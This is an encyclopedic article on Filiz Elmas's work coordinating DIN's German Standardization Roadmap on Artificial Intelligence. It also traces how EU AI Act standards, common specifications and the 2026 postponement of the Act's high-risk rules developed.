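# Filiz Elmas: Career at DIN and Work on AI Standardization

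## Filiz Elmas and her career at DIN

Filiz Elmas is a standardization manager who led the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a field of work at DIN, the German Institute for Standardization. She also coordinated DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys existing AI standards and those still needed. It was published in 2020, with a second edition in 2022. In the foreword to the second edition, the computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster and the head of DIN, Christoph Winterhalter, praised Elmas as "the excellent coordinator of the overall project and head of her team".

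### DIN, DKE and the state's interest in standards

A standard is a document in which interested parties agree by consensus on requirements or common terms. Companies and public bodies can choose whether to follow it, unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards define the A-series sizes of office paper and the dimensions of freight containers. Katja Stehfest (2023), a project manager at DIN, explained in the slide presentation *KI-Tauglichkeit des deutschen Normenwerks* ("The AI-suitability of the German body of standards") that taking part is voluntary, anyone may apply for a new standard, and anyone may comment on a draft.

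DIN, a private association founded in 1917, organizes this work in Germany. In her May 2021 talk *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Setting the course for artificial intelligence"), Elmas (2021) said that DIN had more than 500 employees, about 36,000 experts, 69 standards committees and over 34,000 standards. The experts far outnumber the employees because experts from industry, research, public authorities and civil society negotiate the content of standards, while DIN's staff run the procedure. DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technologies, does the same for its field and is a joint body of DIN and the engineering association VDE.

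DIN is private, but a contract with the Federal Republic makes it the responsible German body in European and international standards work, according to Sehnert's July 2018 talk, *Artificial Intelligence at DIN e.V* (Sehnert, 2018). Elmas dated the partnership with the state to 1975. The arrangement leaves the legislature with less technical drafting, because a law on product safety or environmental protection can set the goal and refer to the recognized rules of technology for the means. Standards then specify what the legal duty of care requires in practice.

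The German economics ministry had further reasons to pay for standards work on AI. It commissioned the roadmap, and Robert Habeck, then the minister, made the case for it in a greeting printed in the second edition. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. Standards bodies were also working on AI internationally, and Habeck argued that countries that help write those standards make it easier for their own companies to enter global markets and can apply European values to the technology. In a statement filed in the German parliament's lobby register, DIN, DKE and VDI (the Association of German Engineers) also made an economic argument, citing a Fraunhofer study that values standardization at 1.8% of Germany's gross domestic product. They were asking the federal government to contribute more to the digitization of their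 field, so they had an interest in showing its value.

The ministry has continued its support since the roadmap. In the 2025 annual report of its information technology committee, DIN said the ministry's funding had helped it develop new topics faster.

The roadmap Elmas became known for also came out of government policy. The federal AI Strategy of November 2018 listed "setting standards" as one of its twelve fields of action, and the roadmap was a measure in that field.

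### Posts from 2019 to 2024

The earliest dated title found for Elmas is in a press release of 14 May 2019, in which DIN (2019) announced that it was starting work on the roadmap. DIN asked anyone who wanted to take part to contact "Filiz Elmas, Head of Business Development Artificial Intelligence". The German title, which recurs in later documents, is "Leiterin Geschäftsfeldentwicklung Künstliche Intelligenz". "Business development" is a slightly misleading translation because it suggests sales. "Head of business field development" is closer, where the "field" is a new subject in which DIN wanted to build up standards work.

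DIN's *Wie arbeiten wir zusammen?* ("How do we work together?"), an overview of the organization from March 2020, supports this reading. It lists Elmas as responsible for AI, one of four subjects for which DIN had created a post of this kind. The others were smart farming, the circular economy and building information modelling (the digital planning of construction projects), where the post was vacant.

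She held the same title in March 2021, when the trade magazine QZ interviewed her, and in May 2021, when she gave her talk to the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik). The closing slide of Stehfest's presentation lists her as both head of business development for AI and "Projektleiterin" (project leader) of the roadmap. It is unclear when this entry was written. The title slide is dated 6 October 2023, but the footers have a 2022 copyright, and DIN may have reused an older contact slide.

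A 2023 newsletter item from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gives Elmas a different title. *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*, on the English version of that edition, refers readers with questions to her as "Head of Strategic Development Artificial Intelligence". This could mean a promotion, a new name for the same post or another translation. A renaming is plausible, because DIN's later organizational charts include a unit for "Strategische Themenentwicklung" (strategic topic development), which DIN translates as "Strategic Development". However, no announcement of a change of post has turned up, and if the October 2023 date on Stehfest's slides is right, DIN was using the old title in the same year.

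She was the contact for DIN's *Netzwerkabend Künstliche Intelligenz* ("AI networking evening"), an event for AI specialists at its Berlin headquarters on 16 May 2024. The invitation gives her name as Filiz Elmas-Arslan.

Searches under both forms of her name found no reliable information on her education, the date she joined DIN or any post she held before May 2019.

### Developing the field and negotiating the standards

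Elmas's job was to work on strategy for where AI needed standards, coordinate the people who worked that out, and look for experts willing to join in. This work came before the writing of the standards, which she neither did nor oversaw, though her titles might suggest otherwise.

Her 2021 slides describe the last step of the preparatory work, which came after the first edition of the roadmap was published. For each recommendation, DIN noted the relevant standards committee, the responsible project manager at DIN and new experts who might help. It then discussed the needs with the committee managers. A topic could enter the formal system only if a committee took it on.

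Recruitment mattered because standards committees depend on their members' expertise, and AI specialists did not usually attend standards meetings. Wahlster and Winterhalter argued in their foreword that Germany had to bring AI experts into its own standards bodies if it wanted its interests to count in international AI standards. In a later brochure on the implementation of the roadmap, DIN reported that it had introduced 289 AI experts to standards work. Of these, 65 joined standards committees. The other 224 joined less formal groups, such as user groups, ad hoc groups and the groups that draft a DIN SPEC, a specification that can appear faster than a full standard because it requires less consensus. DIN did not credit the total to any individual, so it should not be counted as Elmas's own result, but it gives an idea of the scale of the recruiting.

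The project that Stehfest presented illustrates the work around Elmas's post. It ran from January 2022 to June 2024 with funding from the economics ministry, and its staff examined whether existing German standards leave room for AI. A standard for medical imaging, for instance, might assume that a person evaluates the image and so exclude software that could do it. The staff sorted standards into five classes, from suitable for AI to irrelevant to it, and planned to use the results to train a classifier that could sort all of the roughly 35,000 documents in the German collection. When Stehfest gave an interim account, they had labelled 200 standards in the medical pilot. AI was irrelevant to 124 of them. Of the other 76, none was fully suitable, 32 were nearly so, 37 were suitable only with severe restrictions and 7 were unsuitable. Elmas is listed first among three contacts on the closing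 slide, but the slides do not specify her part in the project.

AI standards are negotiated in the joint AI committee of DIN and DKE (NA 043-01-42 GA). According to a May 2023 presentation by its deputy chair, *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene* ("AI standardization at national and international level") (Höhndorf, 2023), DIN founded the committee in January 2018 and it became a joint body with DKE in 2021. By November 2022 it had more than 100 experts.

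Most of the joint AI committee's work is what standards people call mirroring. It follows the drafts of the two committees that write the AI standards most important to German companies, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 at the international level and CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 at the European level. It settles a German position on the drafts in national meetings and sends delegates to present it at the plenary sessions, which take place two or three times a year. Individual experts also help draft the texts in working groups, some of which meet monthly. Each country has one vote at the international level, so German companies, researchers and authorities have to resolve their differences before the vote. International standards take precedence over European ones, so the European bodies are supposed to adopt them unchanged where they can and write their own only where no international standard exists or a particular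 European interest justifies it.

Elmas held none of the posts that Höhndorf listed for this committee. Tarek Besold was its chair, Höhndorf was the deputy, and Katharina Sehnert, a senior project manager, was the contact at DIN. Sehnert was involved with the subject before the first record of Elmas's post. She presented DIN's AI work in July 2018, ten months before the press release that announced the roadmap.

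The two sides were nonetheless closely linked. The joint AI committee had an ad hoc group for the roadmap's recommendations, through which the results of the project Elmas coordinated could reach the people with the power to act on them. Some staff also worked on both sides. Stehfest's slides list Adrian Seeliger as a project manager both in business development for AI and in DIN's standards committee for information technology, which includes the joint AI committee.

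### Her present role

Sources conflict on Elmas's current role, and most of those that still place her at DIN are web pages of uncertain age. DIN's main English page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, still named her as the contact in April 2026. However, it also described the AI Act as a draft, although the Act had been in force since August 2024, and it advertised several events from early 2023. If the page had not been revised since then, the contact details may be just as old. A companion page, *AI and standardization projects*, named her as late as August 2026. In January 2026 DIN's website also had a contact form headed "Message to Filiz Elmas", but this is weak evidence because such forms can stay online long after a person has changed jobs.

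A parallel version of the main page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* as it stood in December 2025, instead names Anna Petschulies as the contact. This copy is several months older than the copies that name Elmas, so the order of the dates cannot settle whether there was a handover. More probably, DIN had two versions of the page online and kept only one up to date.

AI & Data Summit's *Anna Petschulies*, a speaker biography for a Berlin conference, describes Petschulies as project coordinator at the "DIN AI Office", responsible for strategically coordinating AI initiatives. She also manages the joint AI committee. In 2023 Elmas represented the strategic side of this work and Sehnert was the contact for the committee, so DIN appears to have brought the two tasks closer together. The same conference's programme for 23 September 2026, AI & Data Summit's *Standardization for the EU AI Act*, lists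 Amelie Buss, a strategic coordinator at DIN, as the keynote speaker on standards for the AI Act. This suggests that other people now represent DIN's AI work in public, at least some of the time. These sources do not show whether Elmas works alongside them, has moved to another subject or has left DIN.

DIN's organizational charts do not help much either. The charts for January 2025 (DIN, 2025) and April 2026 (DIN, 2026) both place strategic development under Joachim Lonien and do not list Elmas. However, both charts list no one below the heads of larger units, and they no longer show the post for AI or those for smart farming, the circular economy and building information modelling. A person in charge of a single topic could work in Lonien's unit without appearing on either chart. The invitation to the networking evening of May 2024 therefore remains the last firmly dated document in which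 DIN presents Elmas as a contact for its AI work.

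## How she coordinated Germany's AI standardization roadmap

The federal AI Strategy of November 2018 called for the roadmap as a joint project with DIN, and Elmas coordinated it (Rusch, 2019). The roadmap is a planning document and sets no requirements for companies to follow. The headline of Rusch's article on the Hannover Messe trade fair's website, *Artificial intelligence is getting its own DIN standard*, wrongly suggests that the roadmap is a standard.

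### The people who set the direction

On 1 August 2019, the ministry, DIN and representatives of industry, politics, research and civil society founded an 18-person steering group to structure the roadmap and set the direction for the experts who would draft it. In a DIN press release the next day, *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019), Elmas promised "an open and transparent process" and publication in time for the government's 2020 Digital Summit.

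Wolfgang Wahlster headed the steering group. He was chief executive advisor of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and belonged to the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national AI forum. Stefan Schnorr, head of digital and innovation policy at the economics ministry, represented the federal government, and Christoph Winterhalter, chairman of the executive board of DIN, represented Elmas's employer.

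In 2019 Dieter Wegener was listed as a member from Siemens. He was listed as DKE's representative only later, in the group that replaced the steering group. The member lists don't mention any office he held at DKE. Michael Teigeler chaired DKE's board of directors when the first edition came out.

Elmas's staff counterpart at VDE was Sebastian Hallensleben, its head of digitalization and AI. DIN's *Recommendations for AI Standardization*, an English summary of the roadmap's first edition, lists both as contacts.

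Elmas ran a project that Wahlster's group oversaw, and Wahlster and Winterhalter later thanked her in print. No source describes how closely she worked with Wahlster, Winterhalter, Schnorr or Wegener from day to day.

### How the first edition came about

Public work on the roadmap began on 16 October 2019 with an event at the economics ministry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence requires standards and specifications* (2019) reported that more than 300 people attended and discussed the content in seven workshops. Each workshop topic then got its own working group. Four groups dealt with questions that arise wherever companies use AI: basic topics (such as terminology), ethics, quality and certification, and IT security. The other three covered industrial automation, mobility and logistics, and medicine.

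When Elmas gave her talk in May 2021, the steering group had 20 members. Microsoft, the digital industry association Bitkom and the federal research ministry had joined, while an association of medium-sized IT companies was no longer on the list. The steering group is at the top of her project chart. The group gave the working groups strategic direction and received their reports, and the heads of the working groups also exchanged views with one another. DIN coordinated the project by setting up the groups, planning communications and building an online platform for the experts.

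The working groups started in January 2020 and finished the manuscript in July, after more than 60 meetings. About 300 experts took part, and 180 of them wrote the text. The edited roadmap ran to 236 pages. DIN, DKE and the ministry presented it at the Digital Summit on 30 November 2020. *AI* (2020), DIN's press release for the launch, rounds the length to 200 pages and describes the work as taking about a year, counted from the October event.

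Sources give different numbers of needs for the first edition. Elmas's slides give "more than 70", the second edition of the roadmap gives 78, and DIN counts 83 in *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), a brochure about its progress with the first edition up to February 2024. The brochure's total includes the five overarching recommendations, which probably explains the difference between 78 and 83. Only 46 of the 83 items were addressed to standards bodies. Of the rest, ten called for research, eleven were for lawmakers and eleven were classed as notes.

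The five recommendations were broader than the individual needs. The table lists each recommendation and the committee, document or project DIN had matched it to by February 2024.

| Recommendation | Purpose | DIN's match by February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data reference models | Let AI systems from different companies exchange data securely and reliably | The joint AI committee |
| A basic security standard for AI | Bring existing IT security standards and tests under one umbrella and add what is specific to AI | DIN's committee for IT security techniques |
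| An initial criticality check | Establish quickly whether an AI system could endanger fundamental rights or democratic values at all, so that harmless uses stay free of further checks | ISO/IEC 42005, then a draft international standard |
| A national "Trusted AI" programme | Develop reproducible tests as a basis for certification | The research project Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI") |
| Analysis of use cases | Work out from typical industrial applications which standards are missing | ISO/IEC TR 24030, a technical report on AI use cases |

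### One recommendation on its way into standards work

The "Trusted AI" recommendation addressed a lack of reliable quality criteria and test procedures for AI systems, which the experts warned could hold back the technology's economic growth.

In the first quarter of 2021, DIN held six workshops on the roadmap's results, including one on quality and certification. About 500 people registered for the series. Participants discussed and ranked the standardization needs, and DIN used the rankings to judge how urgent each one was. It also assessed whether the experts had described each need precisely enough for a committee to start work. DIN then approached the managers of the relevant committees with this information.

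"Trusted AI" led to the project Zertifizierte KI, which started in March 2021 with a budget of about €10.8 million and was due to run until February 2026. The project aimed to develop test criteria and methods ready for standardization, build testing tools and turn the results into commercial services. "Trusted AI" also led to a working group on AI quality and test procedures in the joint AI committee. DIN listed this group among the new bodies dealing with needs from the roadmap.

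The second edition's first recommendation again called for a conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI. By December 2024, DIN had matched this recommendation to a project called AICRIS and to ISO/IEC 42006, which was still a draft. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that audit organizations' AI management systems, so it does not provide the tests for individual AI systems that the first edition had found missing.

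### A group with a government mandate

In May 2021 the federal ministries for economic affairs, research and labour replaced the steering group with a coordination group for AI standardization and conformity. Its mandate was to implement the roadmap. The ministries also wanted it to help shape the European rules on AI, have existing standards checked for their suitability for AI, and update the roadmap. According to eco, the association of the internet industry, which had a seat in the group, the group's topics also included professional and academic training.

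Wahlster, Winterhalter and Wegener moved from the old group to the new one. Schnorr was on the initial list of members, but by the end of 2022 Daniela Brönstrup represented the economics ministry. The new group also included the trade union IG Metall and Superrr Lab, a civil society organization, neither of which had been in the steering group.

The second edition puts the membership at 17. Another 24 people, including Hallensleben and Tarek Besold, formed an expert group that supported the members and kept in touch with related initiatives. Besold had been in the original steering group and chaired the joint AI committee, which would negotiate many of the standards, so the planners had a direct link to that committee.

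### The second edition

Work on the second edition started on 20 January 2022 with an online event for more than 600 people. DIN's web page *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* dates the event to January 2021, but this must be a mistake, since the second edition gives 2022 and the six workshops on the first edition did not take place until early 2021.

More than 570 experts contributed this time, in nine working groups that met entirely online. Ethics became part of the basic topics, and the roadmap added financial services, energy and the environment, and "sociotechnical systems", which covers how people and organizations work with AI. Some of the new subjects came from the 2021 workshops, where DIN had asked which other sectors the roadmap should cover and the answers included financial services and sustainability. The groups also had the new task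 of finding out what standards companies would need to comply with the planned AI Act.

The finished roadmap identified more than 116 needs and made six recommendations:

- a certification programme for trustworthy AI systems that applies across industries
- data infrastructures and standards for data quality
- treating humans as part of the system throughout the life cycle of an AI system
- rules for assessing medical systems that continue to learn
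- best practices and safeguards for AI in mobility
- common data standards and dynamic modelling for efficient and sustainable AI systems

The coordination group and the heads of the working groups adopted the recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting. According to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*, Robert Habeck, then economics minister, received the document at the Digital Summit on 9 December 2022, and DIN, DKE and the ministry presented the results online on 26 January 2023. DIN counted more than 900 viewers and listed Elmas as the contact for the event.

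In the foreword to DIN and DKE's *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), Wahlster and Winterhalter call Elmas "Leiterin der Geschäftsstelle des Gesamtprojekts", or head of the office that ran the whole project. The English version translates this less specifically as "coordinator of the overall project". She is the only person they thank by name. Winterhalter was praising a member of his own staff, but Wahlster came from outside DIN.

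The praise is for running the project, which fits the other sources. Elmas was not a member of the steering group or the coordination group. The work on the content was led by the 16 people who headed the second edition's nine working groups. They came from companies, research institutes, a foundation and a federal agency, and none of them worked for DIN or DKE. Wahlster and Winterhalter also wrote that the edition could not have been finished on time without its volunteer experts. Elmas can therefore take credit for organizing the process that brought two editions to publication, while the findings and recommendations are the work of the roadmap's hundreds of contributors.

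### What came of the recommendations

The latest status report found, DIN's brochure *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), gives the status as of 4 December 2024. It counts 122 items in the roadmap's second edition, a total that again appears to include the overarching recommendations. Standards bodies were responsible for 88 items, researchers for 14 and lawmakers for nine.

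DIN sorted the 88 standards needs into six groups, from "not yet dealt with" to "implemented", with a separate group for partly met needs. No group contained more than 35% of the 88 needs, so at most 31 had been fully met two years after publication.

Progress on the six recommendations was uneven. DIN listed many standards, drafts and specifications for medicine and mobility, but for the recommendation to treat humans as part of the system, it could report only that an ergonomics committee was discussing the matter.

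The roadmap did not necessarily lead to the standards that DIN lists under its recommendations. DIN matched the recommendation on data quality to the ISO/IEC 5259 series, but Elmas's slides show that an international committee was already drafting that series in May 2021, 19 months before the roadmap's second edition appeared. The report on use cases in the table above had also reached the committee-draft stage by then, only six months after the first edition, so work on it probably began before that edition. The roadmap may still have helped to bring German experts into such work.

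The new committees and projects in Germany are better evidence of the roadmap's influence. By December 2024 they included committees on AI in medicine and healthcare and on AI in non-destructive testing (inspecting materials and components without damaging them), as well as a joint working group on natural language processing. Other groups were writing specifications on the fairness of AI in the financial sector and on requirements for AI testing tools. DIN described all of these as dealing with the roadmap's needs "among other things", so the roadmap may not have been the only reason for them.

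The number of AI experts recruited also grew, from 289 by July 2024 to 346 by December, according to DIN's count. Over the same period, the number of them who had joined standards committees rose from 65 to 85. DIN's brochure on the first edition gives a separate count of 181 experts, which can't simply be added to the 346 because some people may appear in both.

Agreement was slow even with more experts involved. In its annual report for 2025, DIN's information technology committee wrote that consensus on standards for the AI Act was still very difficult to reach and that the work would miss the European Commission's deadline.

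### Checking the standards that already existed

The federal AI Strategy also called for a review of existing standards, which became the AI-readiness project of 2022 to 2024. The project included the medical pilot that Stehfest presented. DIN coordinated the project with the Fraunhofer Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Alliance, DIN Media and DIN Solutions.

According to DIN's project page, specialists in AI and in standards first met in workshops to agree on criteria for judging whether a standard is "AI-ready". Selected committees then tried the criteria on their own standards, with pilots in the automotive industry, medicine and mechanical engineering. Where a standard failed, the project was to recommend how to revise it. Involving both groups mattered because committee members knew what a standard was meant to achieve and the Fraunhofer researchers knew what AI could do, but neither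 necessarily knew both.

A second, smaller aim of the project was to prepare for standards that software can read and apply automatically. An engineer usually has to read a standard and transfer its requirements into a company's systems by hand. DIN expected that automating this would save work, particularly for companies.

DIN lists Elmas as the contact for the project. This is weaker evidence of her role than the roadmap's press release and foreword, which state that she coordinated the roadmap. A contact may lead a project or only answer questions about it, and on the project page DIN does not credit her with any of the results.

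### No third edition so far

DIN and DKE call the roadmap a "living document" and promised regular updates. The first two editions appeared two years apart, so a third might have been expected around the end of 2024. Searches found no third edition and no status report later than the December 2024 brochure. The coordination group still has a page on DIN's website, with Amelie Victoria Buss now listed as the contact.

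## Her public case for AI standards

Elmas makes her case in her own name in two sources from 2021, the March interview with the trade magazine QZ and the talk to the German Informatics Society on 27 May. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April, after the interview but before the talk. A limited search found no later interviews or talks, though some may exist. She was speaking as a representative of DIN, and some of her views may have changed since.

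### From shared terms to trust

In the interview, Elmas argued that AI systems need shared terms and open interfaces. An interface is open if its specification is available to everyone, so that one company can connect its software to another's. Without shared terms, a supplier and a customer can both write "robust" into a contract and mean different things by it. In her May talk, Elmas extended the argument to data, saying that standard formats make systems compatible and that data reference models (agreed descriptions of how data is structured and what it means) let them work together. The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, was still a committee draft at the time.

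Elmas left it to society and politics to decide what AI should be allowed to do. Technical standards then help put their values into practice. For instance, a parliament might decide that hiring software must not discriminate, and a standard could describe how to measure whether it does. DIN already had a specification on quality requirements for video-based methods of selecting staff, one of six AI specifications that Elmas listed in her talk.

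The division between values and technique is hard to maintain. Anyone who writes a test for discrimination has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, which is partly a political question, so it matters who sits on the committees. Anyone may apply to join, but according to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025* ("Annual report 2025"), a seat on one of its information technology committees costs €1,350 plus tax for 2026. Public authorities and university researchers are exempt, but small companies and associations have to pay, and the fee will be a greater burden for them than for a large manufacturer.

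Elmas also argued that standards can lead to trust in AI, because quality criteria and test methods make certification possible and certification supports trust. Certifiers need to know what to look for and how to measure it, and customers who cannot inspect a system can then rely on a certifier who has. In her slides, she says certification would help to secure reliability, robustness and functional safety, and concludes that society and business would trust AI more. She gives no evidence there for this conclusion. DIN makes much the same case on its page about AI projects, where it attributes the public's critical view of AI to ethical concerns. The argument is plausible, but a certificate is only as good as the tests behind it, and according to the roadmap's first edition, suitable tests were missing.

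She also wanted to standardize only where necessary. A standard that fixes too much too early can tie companies to methods that soon become outdated. She took this position even though DIN finances itself mainly by selling standards, other publications and services, and so has a commercial reason to want more standards.

### Testing the product and auditing the provider

Elmas distinguished between testing how an AI product performs and auditing how the provider develops, monitors and corrects its systems.

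One of her examples was a smart assistant for public offices. Suppose a town uses such an assistant to tell residents which documents they need for a new passport. Testers would ask it many questions, compare the answers with the rules, and repeat the questions with spelling mistakes or in simpler German. An auditor would ask the provider who updates the assistant when the passport rules change, what happens to complaints, and whether anyone checks a new version before the town receives it.

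Neither examination can replace the other, because the assistant might pass its test and then give wrong answers after the next update, and a provider with exemplary procedures might still sell a mediocre assistant. The international AI committee was working on documents for both when Elmas gave her talk. Her list of current projects included working drafts of ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring the performance of machine learning classifiers, and ISO/IEC 42001, on the management system of an organization that works with AI.

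### Manipulated data and a basic security standard

Elmas also spoke in the interview about manipulated data and a basic security standard for AI, which was one of the roadmap's recommendations. Someone who can alter the examples a system learns from can make it behave wrongly without touching its code. If an attacker relabels enough pictures of stop signs, a model trained on them may fail to recognize real stop signs. Ordinary IT security protects the computers that store the data, but developers also need ways to tell whether the data itself is sound.

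The AI Act later addressed this problem in Article 15, which requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against attacks on training data, among other threats. CEN-CENELEC is working on the technical detail in *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI. It sets out criteria for deciding whether a technical or organizational measure deals adequately with a given vulnerability. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027, almost six years after the interview. No source found connects the draft directly to the roadmap's recommendation.

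### The "back door" in the draft AI Act

The Commission's proposal gave standards the role that Elmas had argued for. It followed the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual method for product safety, which leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request). A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* ("Understanding the standardization of the AI Act"), public authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law. Providers may use other methods, but without this presumption.

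In her slides, Elmas nevertheless criticised Article 41 of the draft. It allowed the Commission to set its own technical requirements, called common specifications, by an implementing act if harmonised standards did not exist or were insufficient. She called this a "Hintertür", a back door to the New Legislative Framework, and pointed to a similar clause in the planned batteries regulation. Her main objection was that the draft did not specify which reasons for a lack of standards would allow the Commission to step in. Read strictly, it would have allowed the Commission to write its own requirements without first asking the standards bodies to develop standards.

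Elmas was presenting DIN's position, which was still provisional. The same slide lists a formal statement by DIN and DKE as a future task, along with talks with politicians and the European Parliament's shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow a bill for their political groups). DIN also had an institutional interest, because common specifications move decisions out of the committees it organizes. The criticism still had a reasonable point, because the public can comment on a draft standard before committees settle it, and the Commission could have bypassed that process with little justification. But without any fallback, the EU would depend entirely on private bodies to make its law workable.

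The AI Act as adopted in 2024 kept common specifications but attached conditions. Under Article 41, the Commission must first have asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and one of the following must apply:

- none of the bodies accepted the request
- they did not deliver the standards by the deadline
- the standards do not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights
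- the standards do not comply with the request

The Official Journal must also not have cited harmonised standards for the requirements in question, and must not be expected to do so within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum on the content of the specifications and tell a committee of member states that it considers the conditions met. Following common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specifications.

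These conditions address most of the criticism in the slides, although no evidence has been found that DIN's objections led to them. The fundamental rights ground still leaves the Commission considerable discretion. It also suggests that lawmakers did not expect questions of value to be settled before the technical work began.

### Late standards and the complaint from industry

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while slides published by the Council of the EU give August 2026. The full set of standards was not ready by either date.

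In May 2025 the digital industry association Bitkom, which had a seat in the roadmap's steering group, published *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards"). The paper argued that work on the standards was too slow and that many drafts were over-detailed and "homegrown". As a result, it said, companies that sell worldwide would face European requirements that did not fit the international standards they already used. Bitkom wanted the standards writers to build on those international standards, including ISO 9001 for quality management, to which it said 1.25 million organizations were certified, and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. It also called for fewer projects, limited to what the AI Act strictly requires, and for at least 24 more months before the high-risk rules applied.

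Bitkom represents more than 2,200 companies, many of which would have to pay for compliance, and it unsurprisingly prefers lighter rules that take effect later. However, its complaint about the number of projects is close to Elmas's own principle of standardizing only where necessary.

The European Commission gives a partial answer in its explanation of the standards, where it says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. This is a good reason for a separate standard on quality management, but it does not show whether the other drafts needed so much detail.

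The standards bodies responded to the delay, though no reply naming Bitkom turned up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already involved in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts and pass them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would then go to public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others can comment. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and address the comments in the next version of the standard.

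CEN and CENELEC defended the package as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. The public enquiry keeps the process open, but people whose comments must wait for the next version have less influence on the standard that companies will use first. This weakens one argument against common specifications, that the ordinary process gives everyone affected a proper hearing. Concern about openness has continued, and on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called for more transparency in this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

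### The Digital Omnibus and the first standard

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal commentary, explains that the high-risk rules would have applied after the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or other aids were available and a transition period had passed. The proposal also set final dates from which the rules would have applied without that confirmation, so companies could still have had to comply before the standards were ready.

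Lawmakers dropped the link to a Commission decision and made the final dates the fixed starting dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start of the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as those in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These extensions of 16 and 12 months are much shorter than the 24 months Bitkom had asked for. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first old deadline.

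The regulation attributes the postponement to delayed standards, late common specifications and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities. The missed deadline met one of the conditions for adopting common specifications, but by July 2026 the Commission had not used them in place of the missing standards. The danger DIN warned of in 2021 had therefore not materialized. The problem for the AI Act was that the ordinary standards process, which DIN had wanted to protect, was too slow for the law's timetable.

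Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time. She mainly objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. Standards can clarify such requirements but cannot remove them.

EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act, was published in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date the standard took effect, which may be why European Parliament Research dates its publication to October. The standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed it and had it cited in the Official Journal.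 It is unclear whether this has happened.

EN 18286 falls on the audit side of Elmas's distinction. For the passport assistant, it would help an auditor examine how the provider manages updates and complaints, but it would not set an acceptable number of wrong answers. The standards on accuracy and robustness, which are more directly relevant to product tests, were still in development in October 2026. The risk management standard was also in development, although CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) had reached the enquiry stage in May.

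By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The original proposal had no separate chapter on these models, and Elmas's slides on the draft law do not mention them.
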